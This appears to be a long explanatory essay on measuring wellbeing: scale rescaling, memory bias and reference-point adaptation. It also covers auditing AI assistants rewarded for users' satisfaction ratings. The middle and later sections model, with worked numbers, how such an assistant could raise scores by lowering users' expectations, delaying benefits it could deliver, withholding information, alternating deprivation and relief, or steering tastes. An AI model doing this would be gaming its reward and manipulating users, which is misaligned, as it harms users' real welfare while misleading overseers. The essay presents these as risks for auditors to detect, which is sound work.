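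These tests are weaker than they look because they rely on memory. With constant steps, a person's calculated change over a year equals today's rating minus the rating they now give last year from memory, plus a constant. The rating they actually gave last year cancels out. If a newly married man remembers his last year as a bachelor as gloomier than it was, his wedding will explain more of the change in the index even if he uses the scale the same way as before. The question about feeling better or worse relies on the same memory, so it can't provide an independent check.

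The index also predicted marriages and births in the following year better than ordinary ratings did. This is stronger evidence because a future wedding can't distort people's memories, although a new romance might. In the German data, childbirth lowered people's ratings by 0.15 points but raised the fixed-bottom index by 0.20, which would help explain why people choose to have children. But bereavement lowered the same version of the index by only 0.04, compared with 0.60 for ordinary ratings. That estimate is very imprecise because it comes from only 70 cases.

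Prati and Senik also asked Americans directly whether their standards had changed. Of 1,627 people, 42% said that their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years before, 38% said it was about the same and 20% said it was lower. Older people reported less change, so a company whose users were getting older on average couldn't apply the same correction for changed standards every year.

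Prati and Senik write that ordinary ratings and their own index both rest on "implausibly extreme assumptions", the first allowing no rescaling and the second no adaptation. They do not try to estimate how much each contributes to the flat trend, but they expect the truth to lie between the two assumptions. For the user with the remembered 6, that would mean a gain of between zero and about one point.

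### Shrinking effects of life events

Harrison looked for a sign of rescaling that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. If a 10 now stands for a much better life than it did in 1991, while a 0 stands for the same life as before, each point covers a bigger difference in feeling. Losing a job should then lower a person's rating by fewer points, even if it hurts as much as ever.

Harrison used about 650,000 observations from the German Socio-Economic Panel between 1991 and 2022. The simplest version of the model is:

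ΔLS(i,t) = θ·(event(i,t) × period(t)) + e(i,t)

ΔLS is the change in a person's rating since the previous year, and θ measures the effect of an event separately for each period of about five years. A fuller version also lets the effect vary with the person's age and with how common the event is among similar people in the region. The fall in ratings after job loss shrank from about 0.6 points to 0.3. The boosts from moving in with a partner and from a new relationship also shrank, though the second decline is less clear. The effect of separation stayed about the same. The effect of a partner's death seemed to grow, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a 37% decrease to a 72% increase.

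Harrison averaged the effects of the five events, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, and found that they had fallen by about 35%. If the events matter as much as they used to, each point on the scale now covers about 1.5 times as much feeling (1 divided by 0.65). If the bottom of the scale has also stayed in place, a recent German average of about 7.4 would be around 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

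Both conditions are hard to check. Losing a job may actually hurt less when new ones are easier to find, and Harrison can't rule out that the true effects have fallen. The method also can't detect a shift of the whole scale, and a downward shift of about four points would cancel the entire gain. If people marked more strictly because they had become richer, adjusting for income should have removed much of the shrinkage, but when Harrison checked, it didn't. Harrison suggests comparisons on social media or changing norms between generations as other possible causes. If social media can change how people use the scale, an AI assistant that talks to them every day probably can too.

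The effect of rescaling over a year or two seems to be smaller. In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2022) used British panel data to estimate how events change people's use of the scale. Changes in scale use usually hid part of the change in feeling. Someone who lost a job, for example, felt worse but also gave the same feeling a higher score than before, which would make the loss look less harmful than it was. Unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on scale use. But correcting for these shifts generally didn't change whether an event seemed good or bad, or whether its effect was statistically significant. This is compatible with the large American correction, because yearly shifts too small to matter on their own can add up over fifty years.

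### How badly people remember

Six years before their rescaling paper, Prati and Senik had treated similar gaps as memory errors. In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), they examined almost 112,000 answers from the British Household Panel Survey. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 and then said whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year earlier. Fewer than half of these comparisons matched the change in their ratings. People reported an improvement their ratings didn't show about twice as often as they reported a decline their ratings didn't show.

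The errors also followed a pattern. A typical woman who rated her satisfaction 6 two years running had a 34% chance of saying she had become more satisfied and a 5% chance of saying she had become less satisfied. For a woman who gave a 3 both times, these chances were almost exactly reversed. Happy people tend to think their lives have improved, and unhappy people tend to think theirs have got worse. If this is an error of memory, a correction based on memory would make any assistant with mostly content users look better than it is, and would make it look harmful to its unhappy users.

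But the 2020 paper assumes that each person's scale stays the same, and the 2026 paper assumes that the average memory error does, so each rules out most of what the other tries to measure. If scales can change, the woman who stayed at 6 may really have become more satisfied while also scoring more strictly. *Perception and retrospection*, which analyzed answers about money in the same British panel, supports the memory explanation. It found that people's present circumstances strongly bias their assessments of past ones.

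Noise, rather than either explanation, may account for some of the mismatch. Fabian points out that in the German panel, people's remembered ratings correlated at only 0.5 with the ones they had given a year earlier. He also notes that when people answer the same satisfaction question twice within two weeks, their answers correlate at only 0.5 to 0.7. An auditor should therefore be wary of reading much into one user's remembered 6. But noise alone wouldn't explain why people across a whole population remember their past as worse than they rated it at the time.

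In two surveys, one of about 280 people and one of 1,050, Fabian found that people could say their lives were getting better while giving the same rating each year. He designed the surveys to make memory errors an unconvincing explanation for this.

A question the German panel asked in 2016 provides evidence against steady rescaling. It showed people nine pictures of how satisfaction might have moved over ten years, such as staying flat or rising and then falling, and asked which fitted their own lives. Their choices matched the pattern of their yearly ratings well. A contributor to the forum discussion *shifts in subjective well being scales* argues that the only explanations are that people keep the same scale and remember well, or that they change the scale and remember badly, and the two errors happen to cancel out. The first seems much more likely. If millions of Germans had felt steadily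 better while their ratings stayed flat, more of them should have chosen a rising line.

### Do unhappy people still leave?

An auditor can also compare ratings with what people do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used data from three countries to study "get-me-out-of-here actions", in which people leave a situation such as a job or a marriage. People's ratings help predict these decisions. If the meaning of the ratings had changed, one might expect the predictions to change too. An early attempt to test this, covering 1990 to 2022, found that the link between low ratings and leaving had become slightly stronger. Its author first took this as evidence against rescaling, but later withdrew the analysis because the method wasn't fully thought through.

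Stretching a rating scale can strengthen the link between reported satisfaction and divorce. Suppose each unit of real satisfaction lowers the yearly chance of divorce by one percentage point. If a point on the scale comes to cover two units, each extra point will correspond to a chance two percentage points lower. A shift of the whole scale could weaken the link if real satisfaction affects divorce most among people who have very little of it. A stable or growing link might therefore count against a shift, but not against stretching.

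Leaving may also have become easier, because divorce carries less stigma and changing jobs is more common. In the statistical model researchers normally use for such decisions, a given drop in satisfaction has little effect on the probability of leaving when hardly anyone leaves, and a larger effect when more people do. Each point of dissatisfaction could then seem to matter more even if nobody had changed how they use the scale.

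People may decide whether to leave a job by comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose other employers start offering shorter hours, and a worker lowers her rating of her own unchanged job from 7 to 6 for that reason. The same comparison makes her more likely to resign, so her rating predicts her decision as well as before, even though its meaning has changed.

### Tools for an auditor

An auditor who wants to know whether users' scales have moved can choose among several methods, each with its own assumptions.

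| Method | What the user does | What the auditor must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective rating | Rates an earlier period on today's scale | Memory errors have a known average size that doesn't grow with time |
| Then-test | Rates their state before a treatment again, after it | People remember the earlier state and don't exaggerate their progress |
| Vignette | Rates the life of a fictional person | People read the story the same way each time and rate the character on the scale they use for themselves |
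| Calibration question | Rates something measurable, such as the brightness of a light | Someone who marks brightness strictly also marks their life strictly |
| Cognitive interview | Explains how they arrived at a rating | People can describe their own reasoning accurately |

Retrospective ratings are the cheapest method. Prati and Senik recommend asking people to rate their wellbeing now, then their wellbeing a year ago. They also recommend asking at least once about wellbeing two weeks ago, to estimate the memory error. They warn against using their own estimate of that error, 0.12, outside Western countries. In a South African sample, the two-week error was more than three times as large.

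In the then-test, which comes from health research, a patient rates their quality of life before treatment and then, after treatment, rates the earlier period again. Researchers attribute the difference between the two ratings to a change of scale. But people who have worked hard at a treatment may want to believe that it helped, and may rate their earlier state lower for that reason. A user who pays for an AI assistant might do the same.

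The same caution applies when a change in health makes the past look better. The paralysed accident victims in the 1978 lottery study rated their lives before the accident higher than the controls rated their own past. The victims may have been using a different scale, or their loss may have made them remember their old lives as happier.

Vignettes don't rely on personal memory. Suppose the company asks users every year to rate the life of Maria, who rents two rooms and sees a friend once a month. If Maria's average rating falls from 7 to 6 while users still rate their own lives at 7, they seem to be marking more strictly. According to Harrison, studies that use vignettes typically find modest rescaling. But a user with a higher reference point may think Maria feels worse than people used to suppose, which would lower her rating without any change in how the user applies the scale. The company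 could reduce this problem by describing how Maria feels as well as how she lives. It would need to start using vignettes at launch, because one introduced later would have no earlier ratings for comparison.

Calibration questions help mainly with differences between people in how they use the scale. Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues studied these differences because most research on wellbeing assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. A question about brightness may identify users who avoid the top of any scale. It would probably miss a change that affected only how a user rates lives, since a user who has seen how the rich live has no reason to rate the brightness of a light bulb differently.

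Interviews take much longer, but they can show which comparison a person had in mind. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, used long interviews to study how people arrive at their ratings and whether those ratings are comparable between people and over time. An interviewer could ask the user who remembered 2015 as a 6 why she chose that number. If she answered, "I'd have called it a 7 then, but I didn't know what a good job was like," that would suggest rescaling. If she said, "I was living in that awful flat, so I can't have been very happy," she would be working out her old feelings from her old circumstances, as Easterlin thought people did.

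## Calculating what a system gains by moving expectations

Suppose an auditor has checked that users' rating scales haven't changed, so a 7 still means what it meant at launch. A small model shows how much the assistant can then gain by improving users' lives, and how much by lowering their reference points. The model's numbers are illustrations, not estimates of how real people behave.

### A model of one user

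Let x be a user's conditions this week, b her reference point and s her satisfaction:

s = x − b

next week's b = b + a·s

The second line rearranges Frederick and Loewenstein's formula for the reference point, and a is again the adaptation rate. When s is zero, her life is exactly what she is used to, and she gives her usual rating. The scale for conditions is separate from the Sunday scale.

Adaptation raises b each week by a times that week's satisfaction. Over any number of weeks, then, it raises b by a times her total satisfaction, which gives:

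total satisfaction = (total rise in b) / a

Suppose a = 0.2 and a user is used to conditions of 5. The assistant finds her a job with a shorter commute, which raises her conditions to 7 for good. Her satisfaction is 2 in the first week, 1.6 in the second and 1.28 in the third. By the time it has faded, b has risen by 2 points, so the improvement has yielded 2/0.2 = 10 points in all. Almost 99% of that arrives in the first twenty weeks, and the total is the same whether she keeps the job for two years or forty. If she loses the job after getting used to it, b falls back to 5 and she loses the same 10 points. A score that stopped counting before she lost the job would include only the gain.

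Now suppose the assistant leaves her commute alone and persuades her to expect one point less. Her reference point drops from 5 to 4 and then climbs back, which yields 1/0.2 = 5 points, the same gain as improving her life by one point.

The assistant gains more by lowering her expectations repeatedly. If it takes 0.1 off her reference point every week, her satisfaction settles at the level where adaptation adds 0.1 back, which is 0.2·s = 0.1, or s = 0.5. Each week's adaptation then undoes that week's persuasion, so b stays at about 4.5. Over 45 weeks she reports about 20.5 points of added satisfaction, twice what the shorter commute yielded, though her life is no better than at launch. To keep her at 0.5 by honest means, the assistant would have to improve her conditions by 0.1 every week, or about five points a year, for as long as she used it.

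### Why holding back can score higher

Small improvements often please people more, relative to their size, than large ones. Suppose the rating is the square root of s. If the assistant raises conditions from 5 to 7 at once, the weekly ratings are 1.41, 1.26, 1.13 and so on, and total about 13.3 over 45 weeks.

The assistant could instead raise conditions to 5.2 in the first week and by a further 0.04 every week after that. Her reference point then also rises by 0.04 a week, so s stays at 0.2 and the rating at 0.447. The total is about 20.1, which is about 50% higher than if the assistant had given her 7 all along, as it could have. Yet her conditions average only about 6.1 and don't get near 7 until the last week. The slow rise produces slightly less total satisfaction, 9 points against 10, but the total rating is higher because the square root gives more credit for the same satisfaction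 when it is spread over more weeks.

A longer optimization horizon makes this worse. Over a single week, giving 7 at once scores 1.41, while a gradual rise scores 0.45. Over 90 weeks, giving 7 at once scores 13.4, while an even slower rise that reaches 7 at the end scores about 29.4. A designer who lengthened the horizon to encourage lasting benefits could therefore get a system that delays them.

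Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?*, studied the same trade-off for a person spending her own money. In their model, too, satisfaction depends on the gap between consumption and a reference level that follows past consumption, though the reference level also depends on comparison with other people. In one example, a person has 100 units to spend over ten periods. The best plan, in which spending rises every period, gives a total utility of 16.1, while equal spending gives 12.

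Their second paper that year, *Happiness and Time Allocation* (2007), explains why raising satisfaction early requires a larger total improvement in conditions than raising it late. Early satisfaction raises the standard for every later period, so conditions must also improve in those periods to keep them equally satisfying. Without social comparison, one extra point of satisfaction in period t, out of T periods, requires 1 + a(T − t) extra points of conditions in total. In the 45-week example, an extra point of satisfaction in the first week requires 9.8 points of conditions, spread over the 45 weeks, while an extra point in the last week requires only one.

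This can be a sensible way to plan one's own spending, because money saved early can be spent later. But an assistant that keeps quiet for months about a better flat saves nothing, and the tenant spends those months in the worse one.

Experimental results differ on whether rising sequences feel better. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) reports that people usually prefer payments that rise over time, even when they add up to less. But Kim (2023), in a dissertation on how enjoyment declines with repetition, held the total constant and found in five experiments and an archival study that pleasure faded more slowly when the portions shrank, as with songs of five, four and then three minutes. Shrinking the portions apparently changed how much people thought they had consumed. The best schedule for a system to exploit probably depends on what it gives people.

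### When part of the gain lasts

The results so far assume that people adapt completely, which they often don't. The Swedish lottery winners, for example, were still more satisfied a decade later. To allow for this, suppose that half of a user's satisfaction comes from comparing her life with a fixed standard of 5, and half from comparing it with the moving reference point:

s = ½(x − 5) + ½(x − b)

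The reference point still moves a fifth of the way towards x each week. Baucells and Sarin's fixed comparison with other people has the same effect. The table compares the two cases over 45 weeks.

| What the assistant does | Total with full adaptation | Total if half the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Raises conditions from 5 to 7 for good | 10 | 50 |
| Lowers the reference point once, by 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
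| Lowers it by 0.1 every week | 20.5 | 10.25 |
| Raises conditions to 7 at once (square-root rating) | 13.3 | 47.2 |
| Raises them slowly, as above (square-root rating) | 20.1 | 35.2 |

The real improvement now adds twenty times as much to the score as lowering expectations once, and the gap keeps growing because the improvement permanently adds a point a week. Weekly persuasion adds half as much as before. Holding back no longer raises the score, since no schedule with a maximum of 7 scores higher than giving 7 from the start. If only a tenth of the gain lasts, giving everything at once still scores higher than the slow rise (26.3 against 24.0), though a shorter delay would score higher than either.

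The figures in the last column hold only if the assistant cannot move the fixed standard. If it could persuade the user to lower that standard from 5 to 4, she would be half a point more satisfied every week from then on, for a total of 22.5, and adaptation would never undo the gain. A tenant's sense of what counts as a decent home might work like this. A month of discouraging messages would be less likely to lower it than to lower her hopes for the coming year, but if it did fall, it might not recover.

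### Happiness as a prediction error

In the model above, people compare the present with what they are used to. They also compare it with what they expected to happen. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) used this second comparison to define happiness for programs that learn from rewards, setting aside whether such programs feel anything. They rejected the obvious definition, that more reward means more happiness, because adding the same constant to every reward would then make the program happier even though its problem hadn't changed.

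Their definition is:

happiness = r + γ·V(after) − V(before)

Machine learning researchers use the temporal difference error, r + γV(after) − V(before), to correct an agent's estimates of future reward. V(before) is the agent's estimate, before a step, of all the reward still to come, and V(after) is its estimate after the step. The reward it has just received is r, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) proposes that joy and distress in people and animals are also errors of this kind.

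Daswani and Leike split happiness into payout, which is how much the reward exceeds what the agent expected, and good news, which is how much its view of the future improves. In their example, Mary is on a budget flight when an attendant gives her a free drink. As she starts drinking it, she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall. If she had been sure all along that the plane would crash, she would have learned little from the announcement and would have been glad of the drink.

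They prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Such an agent's estimates equal the true averages, so the reward and the news will each sometimes be better than it expected and sometimes worse, but the differences average out to zero. This resembles the stage in the simple model when the reference point has caught up with conditions, except that here the agent has learned what is coming.

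An agent that isn't perfectly informed can also be happy through pessimism. Suppose it holds its estimate at a constant v. Its happiness at each step is then r − (1 − γ)v, which is always positive if v is below the worst possible reward divided by 1 − γ. But as Daswani and Leike point out, such an agent wouldn't act sensibly, because its estimates would no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones.

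Milder pessimism is harmful too. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is and get nothing, or lose 1 by moving to a place that offers a reward of 2 at every step. An agent that expects the move to be slightly bad never makes it, and its happiness stays at zero. A slightly optimistic agent is unhappy for one step and then happy until its estimates match the rewards. Dubey and colleagues' agents with low aspirations missed the food for a similar reason.

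Daswani and Leike also show that an agent's expected happiness is zero or less if it has learned how much reward the best course of action would bring but follows a different one. A user may be in the same position if an assistant tells her how well people in her profession can live but doesn't help her change jobs. An assistant rewarded in training for her happiness would score higher if she never found out.

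### Testing the idea on people

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had already tested how expectations affect people's moods. In a brain scanner, 26 people chose 150 times between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they reported how happy they were at that moment. Of the equations the researchers tried, this one explained the answers best for its complexity:

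happiness(t) = w0 + w1·Σ γ^(t−j)·CR(j) + w2·Σ γ^(t−j)·EV(j) + w3·Σ γ^(t−j)·RPE(j)

The sums run over every choice j so far. CR is the certain amount, if the person took it. EV is the gamble's average payout, if the person gambled, and RPE is the actual payout minus that average. The ws are weights, and γ is now a forgetting factor. It averaged 0.61, so money received five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of money just received. People finished with more money than they started with but were no happier: their average rating was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

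The researchers repeated the study on 18,420 people who played for points on their phones, and again found that earnings rose while happiness didn't. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, described in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021). It mostly confirmed the results, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, FORRT's entry in an atlas of replications.

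In this equation, higher expectations make people happier while they wait but less happy with the outcome. The second effect is larger, so lowering expectations raises happiness on balance, but only once the outcome has arrived. Daswani and Leike quote weights of 0.35 for EV and 0.8 for RPE. With these weights, expecting one unit less lowers a person's happiness by 0.35 during the wait and raises it by 0.8 afterwards.

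Rutledge and colleagues suggest that if an airline warned passengers of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and then announced a one-hour delay, the average passenger should end up happier than before the warning. The quoted weights give the same result if each hour of delay counts as −1 and the alternative to the six-hour delay was no delay. An unexpected one-hour delay scores −0.8, while the same delay after the warning scores 0.35 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = +0.55. The weights come from small gambles, so the exact figure isn't reliable for an airport. Rutledge and colleagues also note that raising such an extreme possibility could hurt the airline in other ways.

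Surprise itself may matter less than these results imply. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used tasks in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. People's happiness followed surprises about probability, which helped them learn what to choose, but not surprises about size, which taught them nothing useful.

Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the phone data. They removed 762 people whose ratings never changed, which left 17,658, and assumed that each player expected future rounds to pay the average of the rounds so far. The definition's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.56 on average. Rutledge and colleagues' equation reached 0.60, and a model in which happiness follows accumulated reward reached 0.59. When Daswani and Leike made losses count for more than gains, their model also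 reached 0.60.

Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive. The game could hardly have given a clear result, because the average round was worth only 5.5 points, while a player could win or lose 220 in a single round. Expectations were therefore so close to zero that reward minus expectation was nearly the same number as reward. A better test would use a game in which people had reason to expect a lot. Daswani and Leike's model was also at a disadvantage because they fixed its form in advance, whereas Rutledge and colleagues had fitted their three weights to human data.

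The fitted discount factors may matter more to a company than the correlations. For most players, the best-fitting value was very close to 0 or 1. Daswani and Leike suggest that players may not have known whether to rate the moment or the whole game. Users may also interpret a Sunday question differently, so an assistant could raise some users' ratings with a pleasant Sunday morning and others' only with a good year.

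### Agents that pursue surprise

Gershman makes prediction error the thing an agent aims for. He asks how people and machines come to have goals at all, and proposes that an agent could choose goals by expected prediction error, the discounted sum of all the errors it will meet on the way:

U = E[δ(0) + γ·δ(1) + γ²·δ(2) + …]

Each δ is the same quantity that Daswani and Leike call happiness. If the agent's estimates stay fixed in the meantime, most of the sum cancels, because each step adds an estimate of the next situation and the following step subtracts it again. What remains is:

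U = V − V̂

V is the average reward the agent will actually get, and V̂ is its current estimate. An agent that maximizes U therefore looks for goals that will turn out better than it estimates. Once it has learned the way through a maze, V̂ equals V and it gains nothing more from the maze, so it picks another goal. It also gains nothing from goals it has no chance of reaching. Gershman sees this as a way to build agents that keep learning new things.

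The difference V − V̂ grows if V goes up, but also if V̂ goes down. Gershman argues that an agent would find it hard to exploit this by deceiving itself. If it treated everything as rewarding, its estimates would catch up and the errors would vanish. If it learned slowly to keep the surprises coming, it would collect less reward, which matters if the objective also includes some weight α on V itself:

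αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

That argument covers an agent choosing its own goals. A company that scored its assistant by applying this formula to users' lives would lose much of the protection, because the assistant could lower a user's estimate, V̂, from outside. Each one-point drop in V̂ would add 1 − α to the score, provided her actual prospects didn't get worse. With α at 0.5, that is half a point, the same as the first week's gain when half of each improvement lasts.

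The theory also predicts that people will avoid information when their estimates are too high, because the information can only disappoint them. Gershman's examples include people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. An assistant rewarded in training for satisfaction would have a reason to help them avoid the test.

Gershman doesn't yet have a practical algorithm. He leaves three questions for future experiments: which values of α work, whether the method scales to very many possible goals, and whether it predicts the goals people choose.

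### When tastes move as well

A recommender system can change what people like as well as what they expect. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, wrote down three ways this might happen. They describe each item by a list of numbers, v, and a user's tastes by a list of the same length, π. The closer the match, the higher the user's rating. After each recommendation, π changes according to one of these rules, where g sets the speed:

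- Mere exposure: change in π = g·(v − π). People come to like what they see often, so tastes move towards whatever the system showed.
- Operant conditioning: change in π = g·|surprise|·(±v − π). The surprise depends on how the latest rating compares with an average of past ratings in which recent ones count for more. Tastes move towards the item (+v) if it was better than expected and away from it (−v) if it was worse.
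- Hedonic adaptation: change in π = g·(π₀ − π). Tastes drift back towards a fixed starting point, π₀, whatever the system shows.

If a user dislikes sport, then under mere exposure with g = 0.1, each sports video moves her tastes a tenth of the remaining distance toward that kind of video, so about a third of the original distance is left after ten videos. Under hedonic adaptation, her tastes return to where they began. In the simple model, by contrast, conditions stay the same and the reference point moves. A system can't gain by lowering π₀, because π₀ never changes. The moving expectation is the average of past ratings in the conditioning rule.

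In simulations, that rule produced cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. A recommender that always showed the top-scoring item raised the user's interest in it, and her expectations rose too. Once they had caught up, any small disappointment pushed her tastes away from the item. The system kept recommending it, and she enjoyed it less each time, until she had almost no preferences left. Her expectations then sank until something pleased her again. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological study that has found such cycles, and say this may point to a weakness in their model. They also don't claim that any of the three rules fits real users.

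Their last example concerns two scores that companies often use, engagement (the average rating) and diversity (how evenly a user's viewing is spread over different items). If tastes never change, a standard method called softmax, which recommends items more often the higher their predicted rating, gives the best possible trade-off between the two. Curmei and colleagues then restricted the system to items lying in the direction in which the user's tastes had just been moving. This made the results worse with fixed tastes, but with mere exposure it beat softmax on both scores, because it kept moving the user's tastes in a circle and she liked each new kind of item as she reached it. A company that looked only at engagement and diversity would conclude that it had built a better product and would not see that the system was steering its users.

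### Four strategies and their signs

Training could reinforce any of four strategies.

| Strategy | What the assistant does | When it pays | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Gives a little more each week | Adaptation is nearly complete and there is always more to give | Intensity, spending or hours of use climb while ratings stay flat |
| Ration | Delays a benefit it could deliver now | Adaptation is nearly complete and several small gains please more than one large one | Long gaps between finding a benefit and passing it on |
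| Talk down | Persuades users to expect less | Users judge their lives against expectations the assistant can reach | Ratings rise and stated hopes fall while conditions stay the same |
| Alternate deprivation and relief | Lets things get worse, then puts them right | The company mostly counts the good weeks | Ratings swing up and down, and requests for ratings follow the upswings |

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes how a recommender that aims for immediate enjoyment escalates, showing more and more short, fast, highly stimulating content. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) offers some evidence that users' standards follow recent exposure, as the simple model assumes. Its recommender uses the unfamiliarity of a viewer's recent items, with the latest counting most, to predict how unfamiliar an item she will welcome next. For example, a documentary on a new subject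 would be too unfamiliar for her after a week of familiar sitcoms but would suit her after a week of new genres. When the researchers removed the extra weight on recent items, the predictions got worse on every dataset.

Rationing can be harmless when it only divides up something the user would get anyway. *Hedonomics* describes an experiment in which people enjoyed the same jelly beans more when they mentally sorted them by flavour. An auditor should worry when rationing makes the user go without while they wait.

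*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence that a system can gain by lowering expectations. People planned a trip with what they thought was an AI agent but was really a hidden person. They rated the agent as more usable, and were keener to use it again, when the description beforehand had made it sound less competent. However, people were more interested in trying an agent that sounded competent, and a description that promised warmth raised later ratings. Comparisons also have to be believable. Baucells and Sarin note that telling a child about starving children elsewhere doesn't make the child appreciate dinner. They do accept that people can lower their own reference levels through meditation or prayer, but this takes time, while an assistant can try to lower the reference levels of a million users with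 one sentence to each.

Alternating deprivation and relief gains nothing in the simple model if the company counts every week. Suppose conditions switch between 5 and 7 each week. The reference point settles near 6, and satisfaction alternates between +1.1 and −1.1, which sum to zero. But if users answer only in the good weeks, or the assistant chooses to ask only then, the company records +1.1 indefinitely. If conditions had stayed at 7, the user's satisfaction would have returned to zero.

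Lowering a person's expectations first can also increase her total wellbeing when very bad weeks feel hardly worse than bad ones. In Baucells and Sarin's model, a person who can't afford the life she is used to may do best to consume nothing for a while, so that her reference level drops, and then build up again. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* adds that going without can produce a craving, which could make the relief feel stronger.

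Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. A tenant's hopes may fall because she has found out what flats cost, and a warning about a long delay may be the airline's honest forecast. An auditor can't distinguish these cases from manipulation by ratings alone, and needs records of what the assistant knew and when. If the assistant found the tenant a better flat in January and told her in June, the company should be able to explain the delay.

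## Testing a system over weeks of use

Company records can show that an assistant withheld a flat or encouraged a tenant to hope for less, but only after the fact. A trial before launch can catch some of these problems earlier if it lasts long enough.

Suppose a company has built two versions of its assistant. The friendly one jokes, talks about its day and asks after the user's mother. The reserved one answers the question and stops. The company asks a thousand people to chat with each for ten minutes, and most prefer the friendly one. Engineers then train the next model to be more like it. After a month of daily use, that preference might nearly disappear. The ten-minute test can't detect this, because it measures appeal only at the start. Its ranking would still be right if both versions lost their appeal equally fast, but it could be wrong if one depended more on novelty.

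### What a longer trial needs

The company should assign the versions at random. If users chose, lonely people might pick the friendly version, and its users would then be lonelier than the others even if it helped them. The company should also ask the same people the same questions several times, starting before they use either version. And it needs a group that hardly uses the assistant, because two versions that do equal harm will look harmless when compared only with each other.

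Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette he barely enjoys. The company can measure liking by asking "How engaging was today's conversation?" and wanting by tracking whether the user comes back the next day or is sad when she can't. It needs a separate question about whether the assistant was useful. To find out whether the user's life is going better, it has to ask about things like loneliness and depression without mentioning the assistant.

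### Friendliness in five doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two trials with most of these features, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how relationship-seeking a model was, meaning how much it joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and behaved as if it cared about the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies, each with one warm and one distant reply. Adding the vector to the model's internal numbers made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder. They tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, at five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left its usual behavior unchanged.

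A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can undo it. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that stronger steering made the model seem more relationship-seeking and that its replies still made sense. Scores on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also rose with steering strength, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. People in the trials may therefore have been responding partly to a model that agreed with them.

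In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined the version's strength, whether participants discussed their own emotional lives or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and a follow-up survey a month later.

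### Liking fell while wanting rose

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the distant ones, so about half of the change came from people finding the distant versions more engaging over time. If both linear trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about twelve more sessions.

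Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the warm and cold versions, and this didn't change over the month. People seem to have got used to the friendly style without changing their minds about how useful the model was. The steady helpfulness ratings also make it less likely that people began rating everything more strictly, although they could have changed their standard only for "engaging".

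Appeal ratings peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5 and fell at +1. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had become more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a strength of about 0.28, so developers were approaching the most appealing strength.

The researchers measured wanting by asking people every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with warmer models. People's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and also fell faster with warmer models.

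At the end, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Forty-four percent stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session. People who had used the warm versions for a month also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session with a warm version had no such effect a month later.

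Over the study, 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, or one for every 11 when people also discussed their feelings rather than policy. But the researchers sorted people by the direction of their trends, so someone who liked the AI slightly less and missed it slightly more would count. Separation distress also rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, so the pattern may partly reflect mild sadness about the ending rather than dependency.

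The warm versions improved people's mood more than the cold ones, by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank as the sessions went on. After four weeks, the two groups scored the same on emotional health, measured mainly through questions about depression, anxiety and wellbeing (an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05). For social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others, the difference was 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance. So the extra warmth probably had little effect, good or bad, on people's emotional or social health over a month.

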